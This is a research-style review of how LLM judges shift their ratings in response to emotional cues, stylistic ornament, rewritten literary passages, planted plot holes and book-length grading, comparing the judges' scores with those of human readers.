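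Flips are more informative, but the formula counts reversals in either direction, so a group that the model first ranked wrongly and then correctly would also count. The study also has no counterpart to CALM's consistency rate, so chance may account for some flips.

Unpleasant emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, perhaps partly because the unreasonable claims started closer to the bottom of the scale. With Qwen-3-30B, anger lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by 2.02 points, although the model's average shift on everyday cases looked negligible.

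### What four people did with the same cases

Saim and Jiang had four people rate all three versions of 100 everyday situations, which gave 1,200 ratings. The average rose from 3.82 for the neutral version to 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. The annotators differed a great deal:

| Annotator | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
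| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |

Only the first annotator's judgments shifted as most of the models' did, up for pleasant feelings and down for unpleasant ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models, and call the difference an alignment gap.

Four annotators are too few to establish that. The rise under negative emotion comes almost entirely from the fourth annotator, and it would be 0.04 without them. A different four annotators might well have produced a small fall.

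The gap also depends on the model. Qwen-3-8B clearly reacted more strongly than these annotators, but Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B raised their ratings slightly under negative emotion, as the annotators did on average. GPT-5.1 reacted less than the annotators to positive emotion. The study therefore supports a claim about how some models compare with human readers, not about language models in general.

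### Remorse, relief and the person behind the act

In many of the models, adding remorse raised acceptability ratings and adding relief lowered them. The reverse would happen if models reacted only to how pleasant a feeling was. On cases with broad agreement, remorse raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 1.79 points, and relief lowered Gemini-3-Flash's by 0.44. Remorse also raised ratings from all four human annotators.

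Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse signals that the narrator acknowledges a wrong, which often brings forgiveness. Relief may suggest that the narrator expected trouble and so knew the act was doubtful. On this account, the models react to an emotion's valence and also draw conclusions about the person from it. Pride and joy sometimes lowered ratings too, perhaps because someone proud of a questionable act seems callous.

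The comparison between emotions needs some caution because GPT-5.1 picked emotions to suit the cases. The cases with remorse probably differ from those with anger or fear in other ways. The study used each emotion about equally often, but that doesn't remove the difference.

Whether the effect of remorse is an error depends on whether the judge is rating the act or the person. Regret does nothing for the dogs left in the shelter, so it shouldn't make buying the puppy more acceptable, but it might reasonably justify a milder judgment of the buyer. The rating scale doesn't separate these questions, because its top grade covers both acceptable and praiseworthy acts, and people often praise or blame an act because of the attitude behind it.

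Errors are easier to identify in the claims about what someone deserves. Feeling remorse about cheating on a partner doesn't make someone more entitled to dinner. Yet remorse raised GPT-OSS-20B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.70 points on average. Sympathy for the person seems to have affected the model's answer to a question about the claim.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a test on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in which adding remorseful lines, such as "I feel like I messed up here", made four models more likely to blame the narrator. The effect was modest. Lines of this kind changed 10.5% of verdicts, but the models also gave differing verdicts on about 8% of the unedited posts when they judged each one three times.

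The results are compatible, because "I messed up" is a confession as well as an expression of feeling. It gives the judge a reason to think the act was worse than the rest of the post suggests. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, a model that changes its verdict after such a line may be responding sensibly to new evidence. "Feeling remorse" mostly adds information about the narrator's attitude and doesn't change the description of the act.

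Narrators can also draw blame by defending themselves. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When his post ended with a question, three of the four models blamed no one. When it ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four switched to blaming him.

Results for courtroom statements are similar. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left 68 to 86% of decisions unchanged, depending on the model, but made the average verdict harsher for 15 of the 20 models. The statements mixed pleas for sympathy, justifications and remorse, so the averages don't isolate the effect of feeling, but they show that an appeal to emotion can count against the person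 who makes it.

### Overlooking feelings and acting on them

Saim and Jiang contrast their result with an earlier finding, from *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), that models overlook emotional cues that human raters rely on. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 Reddit dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, and used trained classifiers to identify the moral themes in each explanation. The models raised feelings less often than any other theme, and less often than Reddit users did.

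The classifiers recorded what an explanation mentioned, which may differ from what influenced the verdict, so the finding doesn't show that models ignore emotion. When Claude Haiku's explanation mentioned feelings, the model was nearly 30% less likely to clear the narrator.

One of their examples suggests that the models missed cues that were implied rather than stated. A woman with social anxiety asked her sister to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, and the sister refused. All seven models mentioned the anxiety, which the post names, but most didn't infer from the kind of pill how much was at stake. The top Reddit comment relied entirely on that detail and condemned the refusal as cruel.

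Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found a very different result in *Outraged AI*, which studied punishment on someone else's behalf. In the game, one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or unfairly, with splits as uneven as 20 to 10. An observer with 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving each of four models those people's profiles. Before deciding, every observer rated the valence and arousal of its own reaction.

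Most of the models punished almost any unfair split, even 16 against 14, and cost deterred them less than it deterred people. The models' ratings of their own feelings also tracked their choices more closely than people's did. With cost held constant, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. A model's judgment that a split is unfair may lead to both the bad feeling it reports and the punishment, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the reported feeling drives the choice.

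To test for cause, Liu and colleagues removed the request to report emotions. All four models and the human participants punished more when they had to report their feelings, and the increase was larger in three of the models than in people. This is better evidence of cause, although asking about a reaction to an unfair split also draws attention to the unfairness. A comparison group of people who solved arithmetic problems instead did not punish more, but arithmetic wouldn't have drawn their attention to the split.

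The three studies differ in how openly the emotion appears and in what else the model has to weigh. Saim and Jiang name the emotion in a case that is often a single sentence long, so the model has little other information. A Reddit dilemma is longer, and much of its emotion is implicit. In the punishment game, the model rates the emotion numerically just before it chooses, and it should weigh that emotion against losing points it can't spend. Models could therefore overreact to a feeling the prompt makes prominent and still miss one they have to infer.

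Work by Shaw and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. Unpleasant passages made models more disapproving of short everyday situations. On long Reddit dilemmas, the same kind of passage moved verdict probabilities by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction across models. None of these studies takes one case and varies only how openly the emotion appears, so the explanation remains a conjecture. If it is correct, it matters for fiction, where much of the emotion is implicit. A model judging Nora's story could reward the word "heartbroken" and miss the emotion implied by the shopping list in her father's coat.

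### Whether larger models are steadier

Saim and Jiang report that more capable models are less susceptible. The average shifts fit this fairly well. Llama-3.3-70B moved less than Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash moved least. The flip rates show the same pattern, although the variation in Qwen-3-30B's ratings shows that a larger model's individual verdicts can be less steady than its average.

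Shaw and colleagues found only a weak relationship between model size and sensitivity. Gemma-3-27B, for example, was more sensitive than some smaller models, though GPT-4.1 reacted less than the small models in the main tests. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for two of the small models.

Among the simulated jurors, GPT-5.4 kept 83% of its decisions after a defendant's statement, compared with 78% for its Mini version and 75% for Nano. But Claude Opus 4.6 kept slightly fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly fewer than V4 Flash. Steadiness in one task is also a poor guide to steadiness in another. Gemini 3 Flash barely reacted to the emotions that Saim and Jiang inserted, but in Wu's experiment the defendants' statements softened its verdicts more than any other model's.

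In the punishment game, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, gave more weight to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did, but their choices also depended more on the emotions they reported. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar combination in choices between gambles and sure gains. Reasoning made models more consistent and better at maximizing expected gains, but also more responsive to induced emotions. When a prompt induced mild fear in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, it never gambled, even when the odds favored gambling.

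A prompt that assigns an emotion is partly an instruction, and a capable model should be good at following instructions. A more capable judge could therefore be less likely to be swayed by a narrator's passing mood, but more likely to act on an emotion that its own prompt assigns or asks it to report. So the wording of the grading prompt, and not only the text being graded, may make a model's judgments sensitive to emotion.

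## Changing a story's structure or sense

The tests on factual answers and moral cases mostly varied emotion. In several tests on fiction, researchers instead damaged a text's structure or sense and left its feeling alone. Judges generally lowered scores a lot when the sentences got worse but only a little when a story contradicted itself. These two results come from different judges and different texts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

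### Rewriting famous passages

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took passages from five famous novels: Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Moëll rewrote each passage by hand in six ways. Five edits each weakened one feature, and the sixth combined them all. Two reasoning models from different developers then graded the originals and the rewrites out of 10. DeepSeek R1 did this five times and QwQ did it once. The table shows the average drop in score for each edit.

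| Edit | What changed | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Common synonyms replaced unusual words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | Metaphors and sensory details disappeared | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | Varied sentences became short and uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | The prose became neutral and generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | Complex sentences became simple fragments | 2.78 | 3.20 |
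| Combined | All of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

"Structure" here means sentence form. No edit targeted the order of events or the causal plot. The rhythm edit also split sentences into shorter ones, so the rhythm and structure rows partly measure the same thing.

Breaking up the sentences lowered DeepSeek R1's scores more than any other single edit, and nearly seven times as much as using plainer vocabulary. This is still hard to reconcile with the idea that judges simply follow feeling and ignore structure, since the edit keeps the events and most of the emotional words.

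The averages depend heavily on individual authors. Fitzgerald's passage lost 6.2 points when its sentences were simplified and 5.4 when its rhythm was flattened, while Morrison's lost only 0.2 from the change in rhythm. Without Fitzgerald, the average loss would fall from 2.0 to about 1.1 for rhythm and from 2.8 to about 1.9 for structure. The voice edit lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. With so few passages, voice and structure could easily swap places in the ranking, as they did with QwQ.

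The combined edit lowered the score by 5.6 points, less than the 8.1-point total for the separate edits. Moëll attributes this to a floor, since a passage that has already dropped to 4 can't fall much further. Overlap between the edits would have a similar effect, because once one edit has broken up a sentence, the other can't break it up again. With QwQ, the combined edit lowered the score less than the voice edit alone, but that comparison may not mean much, because it rests on a single run and a connection error removed one of the five voice scores.

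### What the rewrites did to emotion

None of the six edits isolates emotion, so the experiment can't compare its effect on scores with the 2.8 points for sentence form. The vocabulary edit comes closest because it replaced some emotional words. In the opening of *Beloved*, it changed a "spiteful" house to a "mean" one and a baby's "venom" to "anger". Simpler vocabulary lowered the passage's score by only about half a point, but the house is still full of anger after the edit, so even a judge very sensitive to emotion would have had little reason to change its score.

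The voice edit may have removed more feeling. DeepSeek R1 wrote that the generic version of Woolf "loses the intimate, psychological immediacy that defines the style", which sounds like a loss of emotion as well as of style. Such comments are uncertain evidence, since the model also praised precise vocabulary that had little effect on its scores. Still, someone who believes that judges respond to emotion could argue that the voice and structure edits lowered scores so much because they removed feeling from the prose. Testing this would require a rewrite that breaks up the sentences but that readers find just as moving.

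A work's fame may also affect its score. In a related test, DeepSeek R1 graded the openings of five literary works, and its reasoning named the author or title of four. A model that recognizes *Beloved* might keep its score high whatever the edit, or it might compare the rewrite with the original it has memorized and lower the score for every change. To test how much recognition matters, Moëll wrote new passages in the styles of five celebrated authors. They averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. But imitations of Morrison and Woolf are presumably worse than their own writing, so the gap may have little to do with fame.

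Moëll had no readers grade the rewrites. Most people would probably agree that chopping up Fitzgerald's sentences makes them worse, but it is unclear whether readers would take off six points.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

Unlike Moëll, whose edits mostly kept the sense of the passages, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, destroyed a text's sense while adding literary atmosphere. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes his method. Heilig began with a plain three-sentence scene in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and had OpenAI's models rate their literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's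 corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and contains no man, street or rain.

Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. He found that they consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. The AFP report gives no scores and describes no control texts, so the size of the effect is unclear. These models are also older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which Lukassen and colleagues tested for its reaction to tone.

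Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterward, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The model might instead have learned the phrases from his published examples without anyone intending it, but in either case, a test text becomes less useful once it is public.

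The high ratings are surprising because LLM judges from 2026 caught absurd reasoning in 89 to 97% of cases when Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM's tests. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. A solution that prices a pen by the square root of a dragon's scale is clearly bad, whereas a string of fractured images might be an experimental poem. Readers admire some writing that is hard to paraphrase, so a high mark for a text without clear sense isn't always a mistake. But a judge that regularly rates such text above a clear scene is an unreliable measure of whether a story is coherent.

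Atmosphere and emotion are different things, so Heilig's result does not necessarily show a preference for emotion. Atmosphere is the impression a text gives of a world or a genre, such as the wet streets and humming lights of film noir. It often conveys emotion, and some of Heilig's words, such as "haemorrhaged" and "void", are dark and intense. But "cryptographic hash" has hardly any emotional content, and technical jargon was one of his main ingredients. The models may have rewarded rare words, dense metaphor or the look of avant-garde prose.

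To separate the effects of style and emotion, researchers could have the models rate calm nonsense in an equally elaborate style, for example about parsley and geometry, and a plain but emotional sentence, such as "The man walked down the street and wept." High marks for the nonsense would suggest that the models respond to style, and high marks for the plain sentence would suggest that they respond to emotion.

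Heilig's result is also in tension with Moëll's, where removing imagery and unusual words from famous passages lowered their scores very little. The two used different models, which may fully explain the difference. The direction of the edit could matter too, since Moëll removed ornament from well-made prose that the judge may have recognized, while Heilig added it to a bare scene. Ornament might affect the score more when a text has few other merits.

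Heilig also inserted nonsense into arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense made some evaluations more favorable and others less so. These changes are harder to defend than the literary ratings, because atmosphere has no bearing on whether an argument is sound.

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that the effect could short-circuit an AI's rational judgment. He said people could exploit it where humans do little checking, for example at journals that use language models to review submissions. But he doubted that humans are very different, and said that almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. His objection is fair, since obscure writing can impress people too. Finding out whether the models are any worse would require readers'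 ratings of the same texts.

### Choosing style over plot when planning a story

Some models favor style even before there is a story to judge. For *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 constraints that an author might place on a story, with 50 each for style, event, character and setting. Style covers voice, tone and narration, while event covers the plot and its order in time. They tested six models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, and one each from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families) with a basic instruction, one that stressed quality, and one that stressed creativity.

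In the main version of the task, Jung and colleagues gave a model all 200 constraints in random order, without labels, and had it choose 20. They repeated this 160 times for each combination of model and instruction, which gave 2,880 sets of choices. Models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints 0.98 times as often. An average set of 20 had about seven constraints for style, five for setting, and four each for event and character. Random choice would give an average of five of each.

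The preference for style was about the same under all three instructions. Although the quality instruction explicitly favored a cohesive plot, models chose event constraints about as often under it as under the basic instruction. When the instruction stressed creativity, models chose event and character constraints less often and setting constraints more often. GPT-4.1 had the strongest preference for style, choosing 64% more style constraints than Gemini.

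However, choosing constraints is a different task from grading stories. A novelist might plan a narrator's voice in more detail than the plot and still think badly of a finished book whose plot doesn't make sense. Similarly, what a model chooses to specify in advance doesn't show how many points it would take off for a missing cause.

Style constraints may also be easier to combine. The models had to explain how their choices fitted together, and a story can have both a wry tone and a distant narrator, but major plot events often exclude each other. A preference for style does not imply a preference for emotion, because style includes narration as well as tone, and narration can be unemotional.

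### Contradictions that barely lower the grade

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories that psychologists wrote to study reading. Each story has two versions, identical except for one situation near the beginning. In the title example, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions, but only one has established that she is a vegetarian. In another story, Tim puts on faded jeans, which makes no sense in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant. The sentence that conflicts with the situation in one version appears unchanged in the other, so its prose quality can't explain a difference in score.

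The set contains 18 original pairs and seven more that the researchers wrote with Claude's help. Six open-weight models rated every story from 1 to 7 for coherence and, separately, for quality, using 30 variations of the prompt.

| Model | Coherence, consistent story | Coherence, contradictory story | Quality, consistent story | Quality, contradictory story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 4.49 | 4.39 |
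| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 4.71 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 | 4.06 | 3.75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 | 5.15 | 5.09 |

Only Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B lowered the coherence score by more than a point. Qwen2.5-7B rated the two versions almost the same. Replacing the scale with a true-or-false question about coherence didn't help.

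The quality ratings matter more for a judge of fiction, because an overall grade usually decides the ranking. No model lowered its quality rating by more than 0.39 points. Even the models that detected the problem seemed to give it little weight in their quality ratings. Qwen3-8B lowered its coherence rating by 1.17 points but its quality rating by only 0.31. A judge can therefore overrate a broken story either by missing the break or by detecting it and giving it little weight. A rubric with a separate coherence rating would help with the second problem but not the first.

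A small penalty isn't necessarily wrong. Psychologists have found that readers detect such contradictions immediately, but that evidence comes from reading behavior. De Langis and colleagues had no human quality ratings for comparison. A reader might notice the cheeseburger and still think the story about as good as before. Some might enjoy the surprise, although nothing in the story explains it. The stories are also plain texts written for experiments, so they had little quality to lose.

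These losses are hard to compare with Moëll's. Simplifying the sentences in famous passages lowered their scores by 2.8 points out of 10, while a contradiction lowered the scores of these stories by at most 0.39 out of 7. But Moëll changed sentences throughout a passage, whereas de Langis and colleagues changed one situation. The models also differ, and the six that judged these stories are small or old by current standards. If the same difference held for one judge reading one set of stories, LLM judges would be favoring good prose over sound plots, and the usual complaint that they favor emotion over structure in general would need rewording.

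### Finding a planted plot hole

A contradiction is harder to spot in a longer plot because the clashing facts may be many paragraphs apart. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models can find one when asked. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. Under this definition, readers can also draw on what they know about the world, since few stories state every relevant fact.

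To plant such errors, they had language models edit existing stories in several steps:

- Divide the story into three acts and list the facts that the first act establishes.
- Choose a fact of moderate importance to the later plot, so that the change matters but doesn't make the whole story absurd.
- Rewrite the story as if that fact were false.
- Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

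Suppose the first act of Nora's story mentions that she never learned to drive. In the rewritten story she can drive, so she takes the car to the shop. Joining the original first act to the later acts of the rewrite creates a contradiction, because Nora now drives without having learned how. A model then filtered out edits that didn't produce a real contradiction, and at least three people checked each of the rest.

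This gave 207 stories with a plot hole, which Ahuja and colleagues mixed with 207 unaltered ones. The stories were mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, with an average length of 731 words. Models had to determine whether a story contained an error and, in a stricter version, point to the sentences that contradicted each other. Nine undergraduates studying English did the same for 50 stories.

| Reader | Short stories, error or not | Short stories, error located | Longer stories, error or not | Longer stories, error located |
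|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The best model matched the students on short stories, but on stories averaging about 2,700 words, the best model, o1, did only slightly better than a program that always answers "no error". More reasoning didn't reliably help. On the longer stories, o3-mini located the error or correctly found none in 46% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 7% at its highest.

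The students mostly overlooked details, while the models also raised false alarms, treating a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as a contradiction. De Langis and colleagues saw something similar when Qwen3-8B described a character's exercising before and after his walks as "a bit odd". A judge that flags harmless details could mark down a subtle story while missing a plot hole in another.

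These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so they would probably find more of the holes. But a model that can find a plot hole when asked to may not look for one when asked only for a grade. Some newer work explicitly tells the model to look for errors. For example, the benchmark in *Lost in Stories* (2026) uses an LLM judge to find consistency errors in long generated stories and sort them into detailed categories, instead of relying on an overall impression.

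The planted errors are also only one kind of structural damage. Deleting Nora's list, for example, wouldn't make any statement in the story false, so it wouldn't count as a continuity error. Missing causes may be harder for a judge to notice than contradictions, because there is no wrong sentence to find.

Some judges grade the plot as a whole. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which three LLM judges graded 200 stories on criteria from the theorist Tzvetan Todorov. He saw a plot as a stable situation that is disturbed and then settles into a new one. The judges reached fair to moderate agreement with human annotators. This suggests that judges can recognize a plot's overall shape to some extent, but without controlled edits it doesn't show how much their scores would drop if the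 plot were damaged.

Judges that miss plot holes are a particular problem when language models write the stories. Ahuja and colleagues had models retell classic tales in a modern setting and checked the results with their best detector. It reported errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. Some of these are surely false alarms, given the detector's accuracy, but others are real. For example, a horse that talks to its owner is normal in a fairy tale, but in a modern city someone should at least be startled by it.

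### Grading a whole novel

With a whole novel, what the judge can see of the structure depends on how the text reaches it. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 recent novels with readers' ratings and reviews from the website Goodreads. The books average 121,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the longest has 397,000, more than many models can take in at once. Yang and Jin compared three ways around this:

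- Grade each chapter, with a summary of the earlier plot for context, and average the scores.
- Read chapter by chapter and revise one running evaluation.
- Summarize the plot and characters, add some excerpts to show the writing, and grade from that.

Averaging chapter scores and grading from a summary both agreed better with readers' ratings than revising a running evaluation did. But an average gives the ending no more weight than any other chapter, even though a bad ending can spoil a book whose chapters are individually strong. A summary makes the overall plot easier to see but removes most of the tone, so the judge can detect emotion conveyed through the prose only in the excerpts.

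A summary can also change the plot. When Ahuja and colleagues had models condense 200 fairy tales, their detector reported errors in 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries. In one story, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he then chases a prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon goes from sleeping to chasing the prince without explanation. A judge that graded a novel from such a summary would attribute the summarizer's plot hole to the author. A summary could also hide a real plot hole by supplying a connection that the book lacks.

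Yang and Jin also looked at which aspects of a book go with high ratings. Among what they call the objective aspects (plot, characters, writing, themes and setting), plot and characters mattered most. Emotional impact, enjoyment and whether the book met expectations were important too. So readers of novels seem to care about both plot and emotion, and a judge that ignored either would be a poor match for them. But these are correlations across different books. Someone who loves a novel may praise everything about it, so the results don't show how much repairing a plot would raise the novel's rating.

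With books of this length, it would be hard to detect an edit that lowers a novel's score by only a few tenths of a point. Yang and Jin found that commercial models gave the same book noticeably different scores from one run to the next, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so they averaged five runs.

### Order of events, and emotion and structure together

None of these experiments tests how a judge grades a story whose events have been shuffled. Such a test would need care because a random shuffle would mix two kinds of change. Changing only the order of telling, such as by opening Nora's story in the shop, can leave the plot intact. But if Nora buys the three things before she finds the list, the list is no longer the reason she buys them.

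No study found so far tests emotional and structural edits both separately and together on the same stories. Moëll's combined edit weakens every feature of a passage at once, but never pairs broken sentences with stronger emotion. CALM comes closest because it used the same set of questions for emotional rewrites and for nonsensical reasoning, but no answer had both, and the answers were solutions to school problems, not stories.

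Adding the separate results together wouldn't fill the gap, because an experiment that changes only the emotion or only the structure wouldn't show whether strong emotion makes up for a broken plot in a judge's scores.

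## Comparing the judge's scores with readers' scores

Most studies of how language models judge creative writing leave the texts unchanged and compare a judge's scores with readers' scores for the same texts. Comparing each criterion separately can show whether the judge agrees with readers more on emotion or on plot, but a mismatch alone doesn't show what caused it.

### Rank correlation in five stories

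The usual measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their size. A judge that gives every story two points more than readers do still has a perfect rank correlation with them. To calculate Kendall's tau, one takes every possible pair of stories and checks whether the judge and the readers put the same story first:

- τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

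Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when knowing one order doesn't help to predict the other. Here is an example with invented scores out of 10, in which the overall score is the average of emotion and plot:

| Story | Readers: emotion | Readers: plot | Readers: overall | Judge: emotion | Judge: plot | Judge: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
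| A | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |

Five stories make ten pairs. On emotion, the judge and the readers agree on the order of six pairs and disagree on four (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E), so tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. Tau is also 0.2 on plot, but it is 1.0 on the overall score because the judge's errors on emotion and plot cancel out. Someone who checked only the overall score would wrongly conclude that the judge evaluates stories the way readers do.

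Some studies report Spearman's rho, which correlates the ranks and would be 0.3 for the emotion scores in the table. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same data, so a rho from one study isn't directly comparable with a tau from another. Other studies report Pearson's r, which uses the scores instead of the ranks.

Real overall scores can hide differences of this kind too. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models and three trained people rate 1,103 practical ideas, such as ways to save water. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.50 (Pearson). Yet the models treated only 17 of 26 standards as important for judging creativity, while earlier research found that people use all 26. The models largely disregarded context such as brand and fashion. In a separate test on Kickstarter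 products, such context changed people's creativity ratings but barely affected the models'.

Averaging over many stories hides even more of a judge's disagreement with readers. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, the best judge had an average tau of only 0.25 with readers on individual stories. For ranking the systems that wrote the stories, its tau was 0.70, close to the 0.73 for a single reader compared with the readers' average. Errors on single stories mostly cancel out in a system's average, so a judge can rank systems well and still be poor at choosing between two stories.

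### Naming an emotion and predicting who is moved

Failure to recognize an emotion is one possible reason a judge disagrees with readers about it, though an unlikely one for single words. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and four smaller models rate words and images that people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings of words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 (Pearson). The correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. Arousal was also the weakest scale across models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.81. The models' ratings varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person.

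The word ratings come from collections published in 1999 and 2007, so the models may have seen them in training. A single word also leaves little to interpret.

Sentences are harder to label. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 150,000 sentences from film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. It matched the human label for 82.6% of the negative sentences, 68.0% of the neutral ones and 63.6% of the positive ones. It swapped positive and negative for under 2% of all sentences, and in 92% of those cases it labelled a sentence negative that people had labelled positive.

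Messerschmidt and colleagues read 457 of the reversals and traced some to context outside the sentence and others to wording such as sarcasm or double negation. One reviewer wrote that a film "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie". People considered this clearly positive, but GPT-4o labeled it negative. The model seems to have confused the unpleasant subject with the reviewer's opinion of the film. A model that made the same mistake when judging fiction would give a story a lower score for being sad.

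Some of these reversals are weak evidence against the model. The prompt told GPT-4o not to use context outside the text, so it could hardly be expected to get the contextual cases right. Some of the human labels are also doubtful. "Shrewd feminist fairy tale" counts as negative because its average rating was 0.39, just below the cutoff of 0.4, but GPT-4o's "positive" seems at least as reasonable.

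In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how someone would feel in a situation when the text doesn't name the emotion. Their benchmark, CEDAR, has 1,166 text scenarios in each of seven languages, and native speakers chose the right answer for each from 14 emotions. The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched their answers 47% of the time on average. The figure is low partly because Dai and colleagues selected scenarios that seemed likely to evoke different emotions in different cultures. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere.

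The models also predicted intense emotions too often and calm ones too rarely, so they had trouble with arousal here as well as in the word ratings. The readers in the study by Su and colleagues agreed much less about arousal than about valence, so people find arousal harder to judge too.

A judge of fiction also has to predict whether readers will be moved, and none of these tests measures that. A clumsy story can make its grief obvious without moving anyone, so a judge could recognize every emotion correctly and still give the wrong score for emotional effect.

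### Emotion against plot

*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Psychological Depth Scale, which covers this emotional effect directly. Two of its five criteria are empathy (whether readers identify with the characters) and emotion provocation (whether the story evokes strong feelings). A third, narrative complexity, covers the richness of the storyline and characters. Five students rated 97 short stories by language models and amateur writers on Reddit. The model judges rated each story in five different personas, and Harel-Canada and colleagues averaged the results. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the readers' scores and those of the two best judges.

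| Criterion | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Emotion provocation | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Authenticity | 0.25 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's scores tracked readers' scores more closely on emotion than on plot. Llama-3-70B's agreement with readers on narrative complexity was between its agreement on the two emotional criteria. Neither result suggests that judges are especially bad at predicting what moves people.

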